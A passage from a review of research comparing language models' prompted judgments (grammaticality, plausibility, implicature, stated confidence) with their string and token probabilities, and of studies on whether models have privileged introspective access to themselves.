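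Whether a model answers yes/no questions or makes a forced choice matters more than how the instructions are worded. Liu and Reiter (2026), in *Linguistically-Informed Evaluation of LLMs on Acceptability Judgments in a Forced-Choice Paradigm*, tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 1,184 sentence pairs built from examples in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*, asking about each pair 50 times. One prompt addressed the model as a linguist and gave long instructions, another addressed it as an ordinary participant and gave brief ones, and a third split the brief version between the system and user messages. People picked the sentence that linguists prefer about 93% of the time. Most of the models did so more often, though they were weakest on binding.

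Changing the prompt moved each model's correlation with the human results by less than 0.10. The correlations are based on only about a dozen categories of construction, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o have the same three values, which looks like a copying error. The individual figures therefore deserve little weight, but Hu and Levy also found that their three prompts gave nearly the same correlations on grammar.

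### Examples and reasoning before the answer

Hu and Levy thought that worked examples in the prompt might bring answers closer to probabilities. Scheinberg, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Explain-then-Process*, tried examples, step-by-step reasoning, and a short explanation of the relevant rule. They used forced choice, partly because preliminary tests with single sentences had shown the yes-bias. For English they took BLiMP constructions on which GPT-4o had scored 90% or less. These are the average accuracies, with the explanations written by OpenAI's o1:

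| Model | Plain question | Reasoning | Three examples | Explanation | Explanation and reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.9 | 62.7 | 65.3 | 72.5 | 78.4 |
| Claude Haiku | 61.2 | 72.0 | 73.6 | 67.3 | 86.5 |
| GPT-4o | 78.0 | 84.9 | 94.5 | 89.7 | 92.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 79.8 | 80.3 | 97.3 | 92.2 | 95.2 |

The three-example results come from a separate comparison that seems to average the constructions slightly differently, so differences of two or three points from the other results are not meaningful. GPT-4o's baseline is also artificially low because the constructions in the test were chosen based on its failures.

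Reasoning alone made GPT-3.5 worse, hardly changed Sonnet, and helped the other two. Scheinberg and colleagues give an example of how reasoning can fail. "Only a popsicle that Danielle admires ever freezes" is grammatical, and "A popsicle that only Danielle admires ever freezes" is not, because "ever" needs "only" in the right position. Sonnet first paraphrased both sentences, and the paraphrases lost the difference in position. It then concluded that both were grammatical and picked the wrong one as clearer. Scheinberg and colleagues noticed the same pattern in other models.

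With three examples, the two stronger models scored above 94%. Scheinberg and colleagues attribute this to matching the surface pattern of the examples, since three solved pairs can reveal the answer to others built the same way. The explanations helped because of their content. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were slightly less accurate with an explanation of an unrelated construction than with the plain question. Sonnet's accuracy also rose, from 79.8% to 90.3%, with an explanation it had written itself, which suggests that it wasn't using everything it had learned. But the request for that explanation included labelled good and bad sentences, which may account for part of the improvement.

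Reasoning at length before answering has mixed effects too. Katzir had argued that more time would not help a model with centre embedding. In *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025), Claude answered hard questions about the most deeply embedded sentences correctly 18.0% of the time without its thinking mode and 58.8% with it. For sentences describing implausible events, its accuracy rose from 15.6% to 60.8%. This counts against Katzir's claim about understanding such sentences, but o3-mini still failed to judge whether they were grammatical after reasoning in a small test by Murphy and colleagues. Reasoning can also change answers in unexpected ways. Most models in *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) read "some" or "or" more literally after thinking.

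None of these studies compares the improved answers with the model's own string probabilities, which outsiders can't get for models like GPT-4o and Claude. Reasoning creates a further problem even with open models, because the probability of an answer then depends on the reasoning text r that comes before it:

P("1" | q) = Σ P(r | q) × P("1" | q, r)

The sum covers every text the model might write after the question q, so nobody can compute it exactly. A researcher would have to run each question many times and count the answers. If all 50 runs end in "1", the count shows which sentence the model prefers but not how strongly, and a researcher needs the strength to correlate the answers with the direct scores.

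### Equal accuracy and agreement

Suppose a model's probabilities are right on a share *a* of the pairs and its answers are right on a share *b*. The two methods then pick the same sentence on at least |*a* + *b* − 1| of the pairs and at most 1 − |*a* − *b*|. If both are right on 80% of the pairs, agreement can be anywhere from 60% to 100%. If both are right on 95%, agreement is at least 90%, even if the methods share no errors. Raw agreement therefore almost has to rise as models improve.

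High accuracy doesn't guarantee a high kappa. Lapa's accuracy is 88.6% from its probabilities and 98.6% from its prompted answers, so the two methods must agree on between 87% and 90% of pairs. Kappa can't be higher than 0.20, however, because the prompted answers contain so few errors for the probabilities to share. Song and colleagues' larger models were also slightly more accurate when prompted, despite the low kappa values in that study.

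Most of the evidence on task demands and answer format can't settle whether answers and probabilities agree, as a comparison of the designs makes plain:

| Study | What it compared | Agreement item by item? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hu and Levy | String probabilities and prompted answers | Yes, by correlation |
| Hu and Frank | Accuracy of the two methods | No |
| Ide and colleagues | Accuracy of nine methods | No, apart from the votes |
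| Wang and colleagues, *My Answer is C* | First token and written answer | Yes, but without string probabilities or grammar |
| Scheinberg and colleagues | Accuracy of answers under different prompts | No |
| Song and colleagues | String probabilities and prompted answers | Yes, by correlation and kappa |
| Liu and Reiter | Models' answers and people's | No |
| Babarytskyi and colleagues | Accuracy of the two methods | Partly, by counting pairs that only one method got right |

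Hu and Frank's result therefore shows that larger models tend to lose less accuracy when a researcher asks them for a judgment instead of measuring their probabilities, but it leaves open whether their answers follow their probabilities more closely. Anyone could compute the correlations for the 19 models in the Ukrainian study without running a model, because Babarytskyi and colleagues have published both scores for every pair and every model.

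## The same comparison for plausibility, implied meaning and stated confidence

Models' answers also disagree with their probabilities on matters other than grammar, such as whether an event is plausible, what a sentence implies, and how likely the model's own answer is to be right. The second part of the 2023 finding, that agreement falls as prompts become less direct, has much less support.

### Plausible and implausible events

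Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024), in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, used pairs of grammatical sentences that differ in how likely the event is. They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral, Falcon and MPT, all with 7 billion parameters. One set was the 395 pairs that Hu and Levy had used for word comparison, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". The other had 391 items in which the two participants swap places. Some swaps produce an impossible event ("The laptop bought the teacher") and others only an unlikely one ("The boy tutored the nanny").

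All six models gave the plausible sentence a higher string probability in 91% to 97% of the pairs from the first set and the impossible swaps. On the unlikely swaps, this accuracy fell to between 71% and 82%, compared with 95% for people's average ratings. Instruction tuning lowered Mistral's accuracy on the unlikely swaps from 82% to 73% and Falcon's from 79% to 74%, but left MPT's at 71%.

Kauf and colleagues also asked the models for judgements with four different prompts. Falcon and MPT did no better than chance on any of them. If a model's probabilities are right on 93% of pairs and its answers on 50%, the two can agree on at most 57% of pairs, so these models' answers matched their probabilities poorly.

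Mistral's results depended heavily on the prompt. On the unlikely swaps, the instruction-tuned version scored 84% with a forced-choice prompt, 11 points higher than with its string probabilities. With the other three prompts, it scored 61%, 50% and 46%. The 46% is for a yes/no prompt, where guessing would score only 25% because a pair counts only if the model judges both sentences correctly.

The results support Kauf and colleagues' conclusion that probabilities were more reliable than simple prompts for small models of that time, although probabilities were not always more accurate. They tested no larger models and did not order their prompts by directness, so their study provides no evidence on whether the match weakens as prompts become less direct.

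### Implied meaning

Someone who hears "The movie is good" may conclude that the movie is not excellent, because a speaker who thought it excellent would have said so. Linguists call this inference a scalar implicature. It does not follow logically, since an excellent movie is also good. Its strength varies with the words. People readily take "some" to mean "not all", but are less likely to take "warm" to mean "not hot".

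Cho tested 60 such word pairs on three sizes of Flan-T5 and three of Qwen2, the largest with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4o wrote 100 sentences for each pair, giving 6,000 sets of items. The direct test compared, for example, the probabilities of "The movie is not excellent" and "The movie is excellent" after "The movie is good". The yes/no prompts asked whether one can conclude the second sentence from the first, and the forced-choice prompts asked which of the two candidates one can conclude. Both types of prompt came in Hu and Levy's three forms: the simple question, the instruction and the complex question.

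In contrast to Hu and Levy's results, the prompts favoured the "not" sentence more often than the probabilities did, except with the smaller Flan-T5 models on some yes/no prompts. The gap was very large for Qwen2, whose probabilities rarely favoured the "not" sentence but whose forced-choice answers often favoured it almost every time.

The next table gives the correlations between the direct and prompted results, with an average over the six models in the last row.

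| Model | Yes/no: simple | Yes/no: instruction | Yes/no: complex | Choice: simple | Choice: instruction | Choice: complex |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flan-T5 small | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Flan-T5 base | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Flan-T5 large | −0.10 | −0.11 | 0.04 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.08 | −0.15 | −0.05 | 0.24 |
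| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.11 | −0.15 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.14 | −0.14 |
| Average | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

Most of the correlations are between 0.10 and 0.25, and nine of the 36 are negative. The complex question gives higher values than the simple one in seven of 12 comparisons, which does not fit a steady fall in agreement as prompts become less direct. The differences between the averages are too small to interpret, because all 6,000 items come from 60 word pairs.

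Cho presents the lack of a stable order as a departure from Hu and Levy, but wording made no visible difference in Hu and Levy's grammar results either. Cho's tasks and the grammar tasks both ask for a label, so the evidence that the match weakens with less direct wording is limited to tasks where the answer is a word from the text.

Cho's study is a weaker test of agreement than the grammar experiments, partly because the "not" sentence was always option 1 in the forced-choice prompts. Cho reports no run with the order reversed, and a model that always answered "1" would score 100%. The Qwen2 models may have done this, because under most of these prompts they chose the "not" sentence equally often for every word pair, whereas people's conclusions vary with the words. The "not" sentence is also always one word longer, which lowers its string probability. And no linguist has labelled "not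 excellent" as the right conclusion in every case, so a high score need not mean human-like understanding.

A more basic problem with the direct test is that a sentence's probability after another sentence is a poor measure of whether people infer it. A writer may leave out "The movie is not excellent" because readers have already inferred it. A low probability can therefore mean either that people don't make the inference or that it is too obvious to state.

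*Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found a similar problem with entailment, where the truth of one sentence guarantees the truth of another. An earlier theory predicted that entailment could be detected from the probabilities of sentences appearing together, because writers avoid redundancy. These probabilities did reveal entailment well above chance, but in the opposite direction from the one predicted. Merrill and colleagues attributed the reversal to redundancy in what people write, which the theory had not properly accounted for.

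In a second experiment, Kauf and colleagues found that whole-sentence probabilities also respond less reliably to context than the probability of a single word. "The girl had a little beak" is odd unless an earlier sentence explains that she dressed up as a canary for Halloween. The word "beak" was more probable after this explanation than after an unhelpful sentence in 90% to 99% of items, depending on the model. The whole sentence was more probable in only 76% to 84% of items. The models seemed to adjust quickly after the unexpected word, and sometimes gave the following words a higher probability than when the context had explained it. Cho's direct score uses whole sentences, so it may have the same weakness.

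Some questions about meaning can't be scored directly from a model's probabilities. In "John infuriated Bill. He", the word "He" has the same probability whether it refers to John or Bill. In *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility*, Lam, Zeng and colleagues (2025) therefore compared four kinds of prompt on four instruction-tuned models. Plain yes/no questions produced the most human-like choices in three of the four models. Asking the models to continue the text, the task that people had done, worked worst. These results show that a prompt closer to ordinary text prediction isn't always a better test, but they don't show which prompt comes closest to a model's probabilities, because the study measured similarity to people.

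### Stated confidence

A model's stated confidence is the number or label it gives when asked how likely its answer is to be right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compares stated confidence with the token probability of the answer in four models that answered without reasoning first. The models answered up to 2,000 factual questions with four options (SimpleQA) and 500 science questions with ten (MMLU-Pro). Kumaran rescaled the probability of each chosen option to match how often such answers were right. In separate requests, each model saw its answer again and rated its confidence in it, once with one of ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain" and once with a number from 0 to 100.

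These are the rank correlations between the three measures:

| Model | Questions | Label and token probability | Number and token probability | Label and number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 27B | SimpleQA | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 4 31B | SimpleQA | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | SimpleQA | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 3 235B | SimpleQA | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Gemma 3 27B | MMLU-Pro | 0.17 | −0.11 | 0.03 |
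| Gemma 4 31B | MMLU-Pro | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4o | MMLU-Pro | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 3 235B | MMLU-Pro | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.46 |

Confidence labels have an average correlation of 0.29 with token probability, and numeric confidence ratings 0.28. The two kinds of rating correlate only slightly better with each other, at 0.34, so part of the mismatch comes from unstable or uninformative ratings. On MMLU-Pro, for example, Gemma 4 gave a confidence of 100 in 292 of 296 usable replies, so its ratings hardly vary with token probability. The correlation is higher for some models. *I-CALM* reports about 0.54 for GPT-4o mini on another set of factual questions, and paraphrasing the prompt hardly changed this.

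Token probability was also the better guide to whether an answer was right. When a right and a wrong answer were picked at random, the right one had the higher token probability 62% to 80% of the time and the higher confidence label 53% to 65% of the time. Reasoning models did not show this advantage. Their final token probabilities are close to 1 after a long chain of reasoning, so Kumaran measured token probabilities shortly before the reasoning ended or just after. In four of the seven cases where this was possible, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better than token probability did.

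Stated confidence carries information of its own. Kumaran later gave each model its answer again and let it choose between showing the answer to a user and saying "I don't know". In all eight combinations of model and question set, the confidence labels predicted this choice better than they predicted whether the answer was right. Token probability predicted both about equally well. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mostly reflects how ready a model is to stand by its answer.

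An earlier study, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026), supports the idea that stated confidence is a separate evaluation. In Gemma 3 27B, six measures based on token probabilities together explained only 10% of the variation in the model's confidence ratings, while the model's internal state shortly after the answer explained 38%. Altering that state changed the ratings, but altering the state that produces the answer's first token had no effect.

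Kumaran's correlations are about as weak as those Hu and Levy found for grammaticality prompts, though Hu and Levy used Pearson's r. But Kumaran's token probability is the probability of an option number after a multiple-choice question, so it corresponds to a prompted score in a forced-choice grammar test. Kumaran therefore compared two kinds of answer, and the result provides little evidence about whether answers follow string probabilities.

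When a model answers in free text, the comparison is closer to one with string probability, but there is no second sentence to cancel out the effect of word choice. A good translation can have a low probability because the model could have used a synonym. In *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense, 2026), Aya 23 and Llama 3 70B rated translations from English into five languages in five ways, such as listing doubtful passages or scoring each word. The average rank correlations with token probability were between −0.07 and 0.16, and asking for a number for each word gave the highest correlations. The ratings and the probabilities were about equally good at finding translation errors, so the low correlations don't mean that one of them is useless.

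None of these studies varied the distance between the tested text and the model's rating, so they can't show whether agreement falls as that distance grows. The token probability can also change with the text before the answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) tested five open models on four sets of questions, keeping each answer and its stated confidence the same and changing only the text before the answer. The answers had an average token probability of 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had produced them, which also asked for a confidence rating.

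The chance that a right answer had a higher token probability than a wrong one also rose, from 57% to 76%, while the same figure for stated confidence stayed at 70%. Stated confidence can therefore look better or worse than token probability, depending on where researchers read the token probability. Most of the change came from the instruction in the prompt, and moving the point where the answer starts made little difference.

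## Whether a model's answers draw on its own probabilities

A model's grammaticality answers agree with its string probabilities somewhat more often than chance. This could be because the model answers using the same information it uses to predict text. Or it could have learned separately how people judge sentences, from the grammar books, exercises and online arguments in its training text. In that case, its answers and probabilities would agree only because both are roughly right about English.

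The correlation between a model's answers and its probabilities can't show whether the answers draw on those probabilities, because different models agree with each other too. Large models learn from much the same text and favour many of the same sentences. Suppose model A's answers correlate at 0.3 with its own probabilities and also at 0.3 with model B's. Then A's answers are no better a guide to A than to B. They would reveal something specific to A only if they matched A's probabilities better than those of a very similar model. A model with this advantage has privileged access to itself, meaning it can report on itself better than an outsider with the same evidence could. Privileged access is central to most accounts of introspection, which is how people know their own thoughts without watching their own behaviour.

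### A test with near-identical models

Song and colleagues tested for this advantage with 1,048 minimal pairs. They took 670 from BLiMP, ten from each of its 67 sets, and 378 from collections that earlier researchers had built from the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*. From those collections they kept only pairs that differ in a single word. They tested 21 open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Mistral families. The OLMo developers trained several copies of the same model that differ only in the random seed, which changes the order of the training text. These copies are especially useful because they are about as similar as separately trained language models can be.

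Each model answered eight prompts about every pair. Five of the prompts ask about English, and three ask what the model itself would write:

| Question in the prompt | Sentences shown | What it asks about |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" | Both | English |
| "Which sentence is grammatically correct?" | Both | English |
| "Which sentence is more acceptable?" | Both | English |
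| "Which sentence are you more likely to produce?" | Both | The model |
| "Which sentence are you, as a large language model, more likely to produce?" | Both | The model |
| "Is the following sentence grammatical in English?" | One | English |
| "Is the following sentence acceptable in English?" | One | English |
| "Would you produce the following sentence in English?" | One | The model |

Song and colleagues then correlated each model's prompted scores with every model's direct scores, including its own. They used the 294 pairs on which the models disagreed enough for differences to show.

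Even without introspection, a model's answers should match its own probabilities best, because no other model is as similar to it. The test therefore has to control for similarity, which Song and colleagues measured in two ways. They sorted the pairs of models into five categories: a model with itself, with a copy trained from another random seed, with its base or instruction-tuned version, with another member of its family, and with an unrelated model. They also computed how strongly the two models' direct scores correlate, which requires no prompts. Privileged access would show up as a stronger correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities than similarity predicts.

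### No advantage for a model's own probabilities

Every model was more accurate than chance with both prompts and probabilities, so misunderstanding the question can't fully explain the low kappa of about 0.25. Probabilities were more accurate for models below 70 billion parameters, and prompts were more accurate for models with 70 billion or more. On the 294 pairs, no correlation exceeded 0.25, even between a model's answers and its own probabilities.

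Nor was there a same-model advantage. Before the control for measured similarity, only the unrelated models differed significantly from the same-model case, and their correlations were just 0.03 lower. With the control, Song and colleagues' regression on the 294 pairs comes to

r = 0.03 + 0.10 × (similarity of A and B) + category term

where the category term is 0 for a model with itself, 0.00 for another seed, 0.02 for the base or instruction-tuned version, and 0.05 for both the same family and unrelated models. Privileged access would make these terms negative. Instead, the last two are positive and statistically significant, so at the same measured similarity, a model's answers matched other models' probabilities slightly better than its own. For example, the equation gives 0.13 for a model with itself, whose similarity is 1. It also gives 0.13 for an unrelated model whose direct scores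 correlate with the first model's at only 0.5.

The results from the largest models are less clear. Among models with at least 70 billion parameters, the terms for the same family and for unrelated models are both about −0.02, the direction privileged access would produce. But neither is significant, and the set contains few models of that size.

Across all 1,048 pairs, larger models' answers did correlate better with the probabilities, but the size of the model that supplied the probabilities made no difference. Hu and Frank had left open whether larger models' answers follow their own probabilities more closely. These results suggest that they do, but that they also follow other models' probabilities more closely. Larger models' better knowledge of English would explain this even if they had no access to their own predictions.

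### What the test could miss

The regression looks for a jump when A and B are the same model. A model that copied its own probabilities imperfectly would not produce one. Let M be a model's prompted scores and D its direct scores, and suppose that A's answers are its direct scores plus random noise. Then

r(M of A, D of B) = r(M of A, D of A) × r(D of A, D of B)

If A's answers correlate with its own probabilities at 0.13, and a twin's probabilities correlate with A's at 0.95, A's answers should correlate with the twin's probabilities at about 0.13 × 0.95, or 0.12. A difference of 0.01 is very hard to detect. This predicted correlation also increases linearly with similarity, so the regression would attribute the whole effect to similarity and none to self-access.

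However, copying with noise predicts that if an unrelated model's probabilities correlate with A's at 0.5, A's answers should match them only half as well as they match A's own, at about 0.07. The fitted equation gives 0.13. How well the answers match unrelated models' probabilities is therefore the stronger evidence against copying in the grammar experiment, and the missing jump adds little. The answers seem to depend mostly on something all the models have learned, such as which pairs are clear-cut.

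Song and colleagues acknowledge that they only failed to find evidence of introspection, and that it might appear in another setting, such as larger closed models. All of their models date from 2024 and answered without reasoning first. Outsiders can't repeat the test on the strongest closed models because they can't directly measure the probabilities those models assign to sentences.

### Predicting the next word

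Judging grammar may require sophisticated introspection, so Song and colleagues repeated the test with the simpler task of word prediction. They built four sets of 1,000 items. Each item has the opening of a sentence and two possible last words of similar frequency, such as "base" and "untrained" after "Some cosmetics additionally use olive oil as their".

The first set comes from Wikipedia, which the models had very probably seen in training, and the second from news published in late October 2024, which they had probably not seen. Nearly all models almost always chose the real last word by both methods. The third set replaces every word of the news sentences with another of the same part of speech, and the fourth strings together random words. These two sets have no right answers, so introspection has more room to appear.

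The same-model advantage did not appear on any of the four sets. The OLMo models give the clearest view, because they include the twins. This table shows the average correlation of an OLMo model's answers with its own probabilities and with those of the other OLMo models, calculated from Song and colleagues' regressions:

| Test items | Own probabilities | Other OLMo models' probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
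| Grammar, 294 selected pairs | 0.134 | 0.145 |
| Grammar, all 1,048 pairs | 0.363 | 0.362 |
| Wikipedia | 0.361 | 0.354 |
| News | 0.398 | 0.395 |
| Nonsense sentences | 0.161 | 0.155 |
| Random words | 0.188 | 0.180 |

None of the differences is significant, but in word prediction a model's own probabilities do better on all four sets, by 0.003 to 0.008. Copying with noise would produce gaps of this size if the OLMo models' direct scores had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 with each other, which is plausible for such similar models. Word prediction is therefore weaker evidence against copying than the grammar experiment.

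### Questions about English and questions about the model

Whether a mismatch counts as a false report depends on the question. "Is this a good sentence of English?" is a question about English, not about the model's probabilities. A model can accept a sentence to which it gives a low probability, just as a person can call "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" grammatical but be unlikely to say it. In the Ukrainian study, one model's answers about the vocative were usually right when its probabilities favoured the non-standard form. Those answers disagree with the model's probabilities but aren't false reports of them, because they are about Ukrainian.

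"Which word is most likely to come next?" is closer to a question about the model, though it could also mean the word that most writers would choose. Three of Song and colleagues' eight prompts remove this ambiguity by asking what the model would produce. If a model answers one of these by naming the sentence to which it gives the lower probability, it is wrong about itself. But Song and colleagues averaged the correlations over all eight prompts, so their regressions don't show whether answers to these three matched the model's own probabilities any better than answers to the other five.

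Low agreement therefore undermines the practice of treating a model's answers about grammar as a display of the probabilities behind its writing. If a model says that "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" is acceptable, a linguist can't infer that the model would tend to write it. Song and colleagues conclude that the knowledge a model uses to answer such questions is real but distinct from the knowledge it uses to assign probabilities. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* points out that if models judge sentences accurately without introspecting, answers and probabilities may test different abilities, so accuracy alone can't determine which method to use.

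High agreement wouldn't prove introspection either. Agreement rises with accuracy anyway, and some prompts, such as Hu and Levy's simplest word-prediction prompt, let a model repeat its prediction without reporting on it.

### Models that learn to predict themselves

The evidence from other kinds of self-report is more favourable to introspection, though a survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), describes the results on privileged access as mixed overall. The best-known positive result is from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), which asked models for a property of their output so that they could not simply repeat it. For example, a model sees "Near the summits of Mount" and has to give the second letter of the word it would write next. If it would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u".

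Before training, models predicted their own behaviour little or no better than if they had always guessed the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 70B on examples of its own behaviour and GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. On new sets of questions, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. In the reverse test, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 training examples, so more examples did not close the gap.

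In a second experiment, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had learned to predict its own behaviour and changed that behaviour by training it further on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no questions about the model's behaviour. Where the training altered its answers, the model predicted its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

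Binder and colleagues also sampled 20 outputs for each prompt and compared how often each answer occurred with how often the model predicted it. After Llama was trained on its own behaviour, its average error on one set of prompts fell from 23.0 to 8.7, but it fell only to 21.3 after training on another model's behaviour. The training examples contained only the model's most likely answers, not how likely the alternatives were. The improvement is good evidence that a model can learn to draw on its own output distribution when it answers questions about itself, though the effect was weaker for Llama on other properties.

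Song and colleagues object that the models needed special training to show the effect, and that Binder and colleagues did not control for similarity between models. Training the models in both directions rules out the explanation that one of them is better at prediction, but it doesn't show whether a near-identical copy of Llama would have predicted Llama just as well. The advantage also disappeared on the more practical question of whether Llama would change its answer under pressure from a user, which Llama predicted correctly 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%. Models also failed to predict features of longer outputs, such as the main character of a story they would write. This fits Binder and colleagues' suggestion that a model first works out its short answer internally and then computes the property from it.

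Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, address the first of these objections. They tested models that had no special training, using four tasks such as predicting the fifth or tenth word of their own reply without writing the reply. On average, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it (p = 0.021). But the study compared different models and included no near-identical copies, so the objection about similarity remains.

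### Reported decision weights

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked whether a model can report how it makes a decision. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, for example between condos for Macbeth. A random set of weights for five attributes, such as ceiling height and square footage, determined each character's choices, but the training examples never stated the weights. After training, Plunkett and colleagues had the models make new choices and used them to estimate the weights the models were using. In separate conversations, the models reported how heavily they weighted each attribute.

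Reported and actual weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Without this training, the same models' reports correlated with those weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about condos can't explain the result. Further training on accurate reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 for characters outside that training. It also raised the correlations for weights the researchers had not given the models, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini.

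Reports of this kind can therefore be informative, and training can improve them. Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether the models introspect. Learning to choose as Macbeth would may also teach a model what to say about Macbeth's preferences, without the model inspecting the process behind its choices. The grammar results are compatible with a similar explanation, since models learn from text both to write English and to talk about it. But Plunkett and colleagues chose the preferences at random, so the model's answers about them, unlike its answers about grammar, could not be right just because they reflect common knowledge.

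### Injected concepts

Both studies infer a model's access to itself from its accuracy. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) instead changed a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, and checked whether its reports changed. To isolate the pattern for a word such as "dust", he recorded the activations after a request to talk about dust and subtracted the average activations for other words. He then added the pattern to the model's activations while telling it that a researcher might inject thoughts and asking whether it noticed one.

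With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the injected concept about 20% of the time, and it noticed the injection before it mentioned the word. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice one. Injections did not make it more likely to say yes to unrelated questions. Base models failed at the task. Lindsey describes the ability as highly unreliable and the setting as unnatural, and makes no claim about the mechanism behind it.

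This gives better causal evidence than the same-model test does, since the researcher knows which state the answer depends on. But a model could notice a large artificial disturbance and still be unable to report a small difference between the probabilities of two sentences. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, reproduced the injection effect in Llama 3.1 405B. Song and colleagues' test, which found no same-model advantage, also included a Llama 3.1 model of that size.

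### What should count as introspection

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue for a strict definition of introspection in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, which Lederman wrote with the three researchers behind the grammar study. They were replying to Comşa and Shanahan's proposal that a model introspects whenever an internal state causes an accurate report of that state. They compare this to someone who wakes up, reads a thermometer that another person has used on them, and correctly says they have a fever. The fever caused the report, but anyone could have read the thermometer. On their definition, introspection must give information about internal states more reliably than any method available to a third party that takes the same amount of computation or less.

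One test of whether models' answers draw on their own probabilities used temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token. Four GPT and Gemini models wrote a sentence and then judged whether their temperature was high or low. Nearly every time, they answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the real setting. In a second study, the models did no better than chance at judging temperature, and no better at judging their own than that of other models.

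Oddly, this definition means that an open-weight model's answers about its string probabilities could never qualify as privileged access, because anyone who can run the model can compute those probabilities exactly, with about as much computation as asking it a question. Answers could qualify only for closed models, whose probabilities outsiders can't measure. The self-prediction experiment has a similar problem because, as Binder and colleagues note, anyone could run the model and look at its output. Song, Lederman and colleagues nevertheless count that experiment as evidence of privileged access in larger models with special training.

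Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that privileged access is necessary for introspection but not enough. All of a model's computations use its internal states, so a task can depend on those states without the model monitoring them. For example, a model judging whether a review is positive bases its answer on its internal representation of the review, but this would not normally be called introspection. They also require what they call second-order computation, in which the model represents something about its own states, such as "my answer was a guess". By this standard, a model whose answers drew directly on its string probabilities might still not be introspecting.

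Singh and colleagues accept that the self-prediction experiment satisfies privileged access, but not their second condition, because the model may only be running its usual computation internally. They object more directly to concept injection, because in Lindsey's design "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual here" are true in exactly the same trials. They therefore added trials in which only the prompt was strange, for example by telling the model that it was obsessed with a certain topic. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern in the original design, but often called the strange prompts injected thoughts. The models still couldn't separate the two when they were given a third answer, that the prompt had been manipulated. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may detect general irregularity, but don't claim to have shown that models can't introspect.

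Lederman and Mahowald reached a related conclusion by examining what the models reported noticing. At the best setting, Qwen3 235B reported an injection in 53.9% of its usable replies, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9% at any setting. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". They interpret this as the model really detecting an anomaly and then making up what it was. They still call the detection introspection, and compare it to a well-known account of human self-knowledge in which people sense something in their own processing and make up the details.

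*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) partly answers the sceptics. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, it traces detection to components that respond to an injected pattern and switch off later components that otherwise produce the answer "No". The base version claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one, and an openly documented OLMo model acquired the ability only when its developers trained it on pairs of better and worse responses. A simple bias towards "yes" is therefore an unlikely explanation. The findings don't answer the objection about irregularity, because a general sense that something is unusual would require a detector that responds to disturbances in many directions. *Latent Introspection* (2026) finds that the signal appears in a model's middle layers and weakens before the answer, so models may detect more than a 20% success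 rate suggests.

Singh and colleagues want evidence of how a model produces its report, as well as evidence that the report is accurate. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked for the first kind in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, using a version of the experiment with fictional characters. Partway through training, Qwen3 32B's choices correlated with the characters' preferences at 0.82, but its reports correlated with the weights it was using at only 0.25. Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although the model was never trained to report. A model can therefore act on a preference well before it can describe it, much as small models write grammatical sentences before they can judge whether sentences are grammatical.

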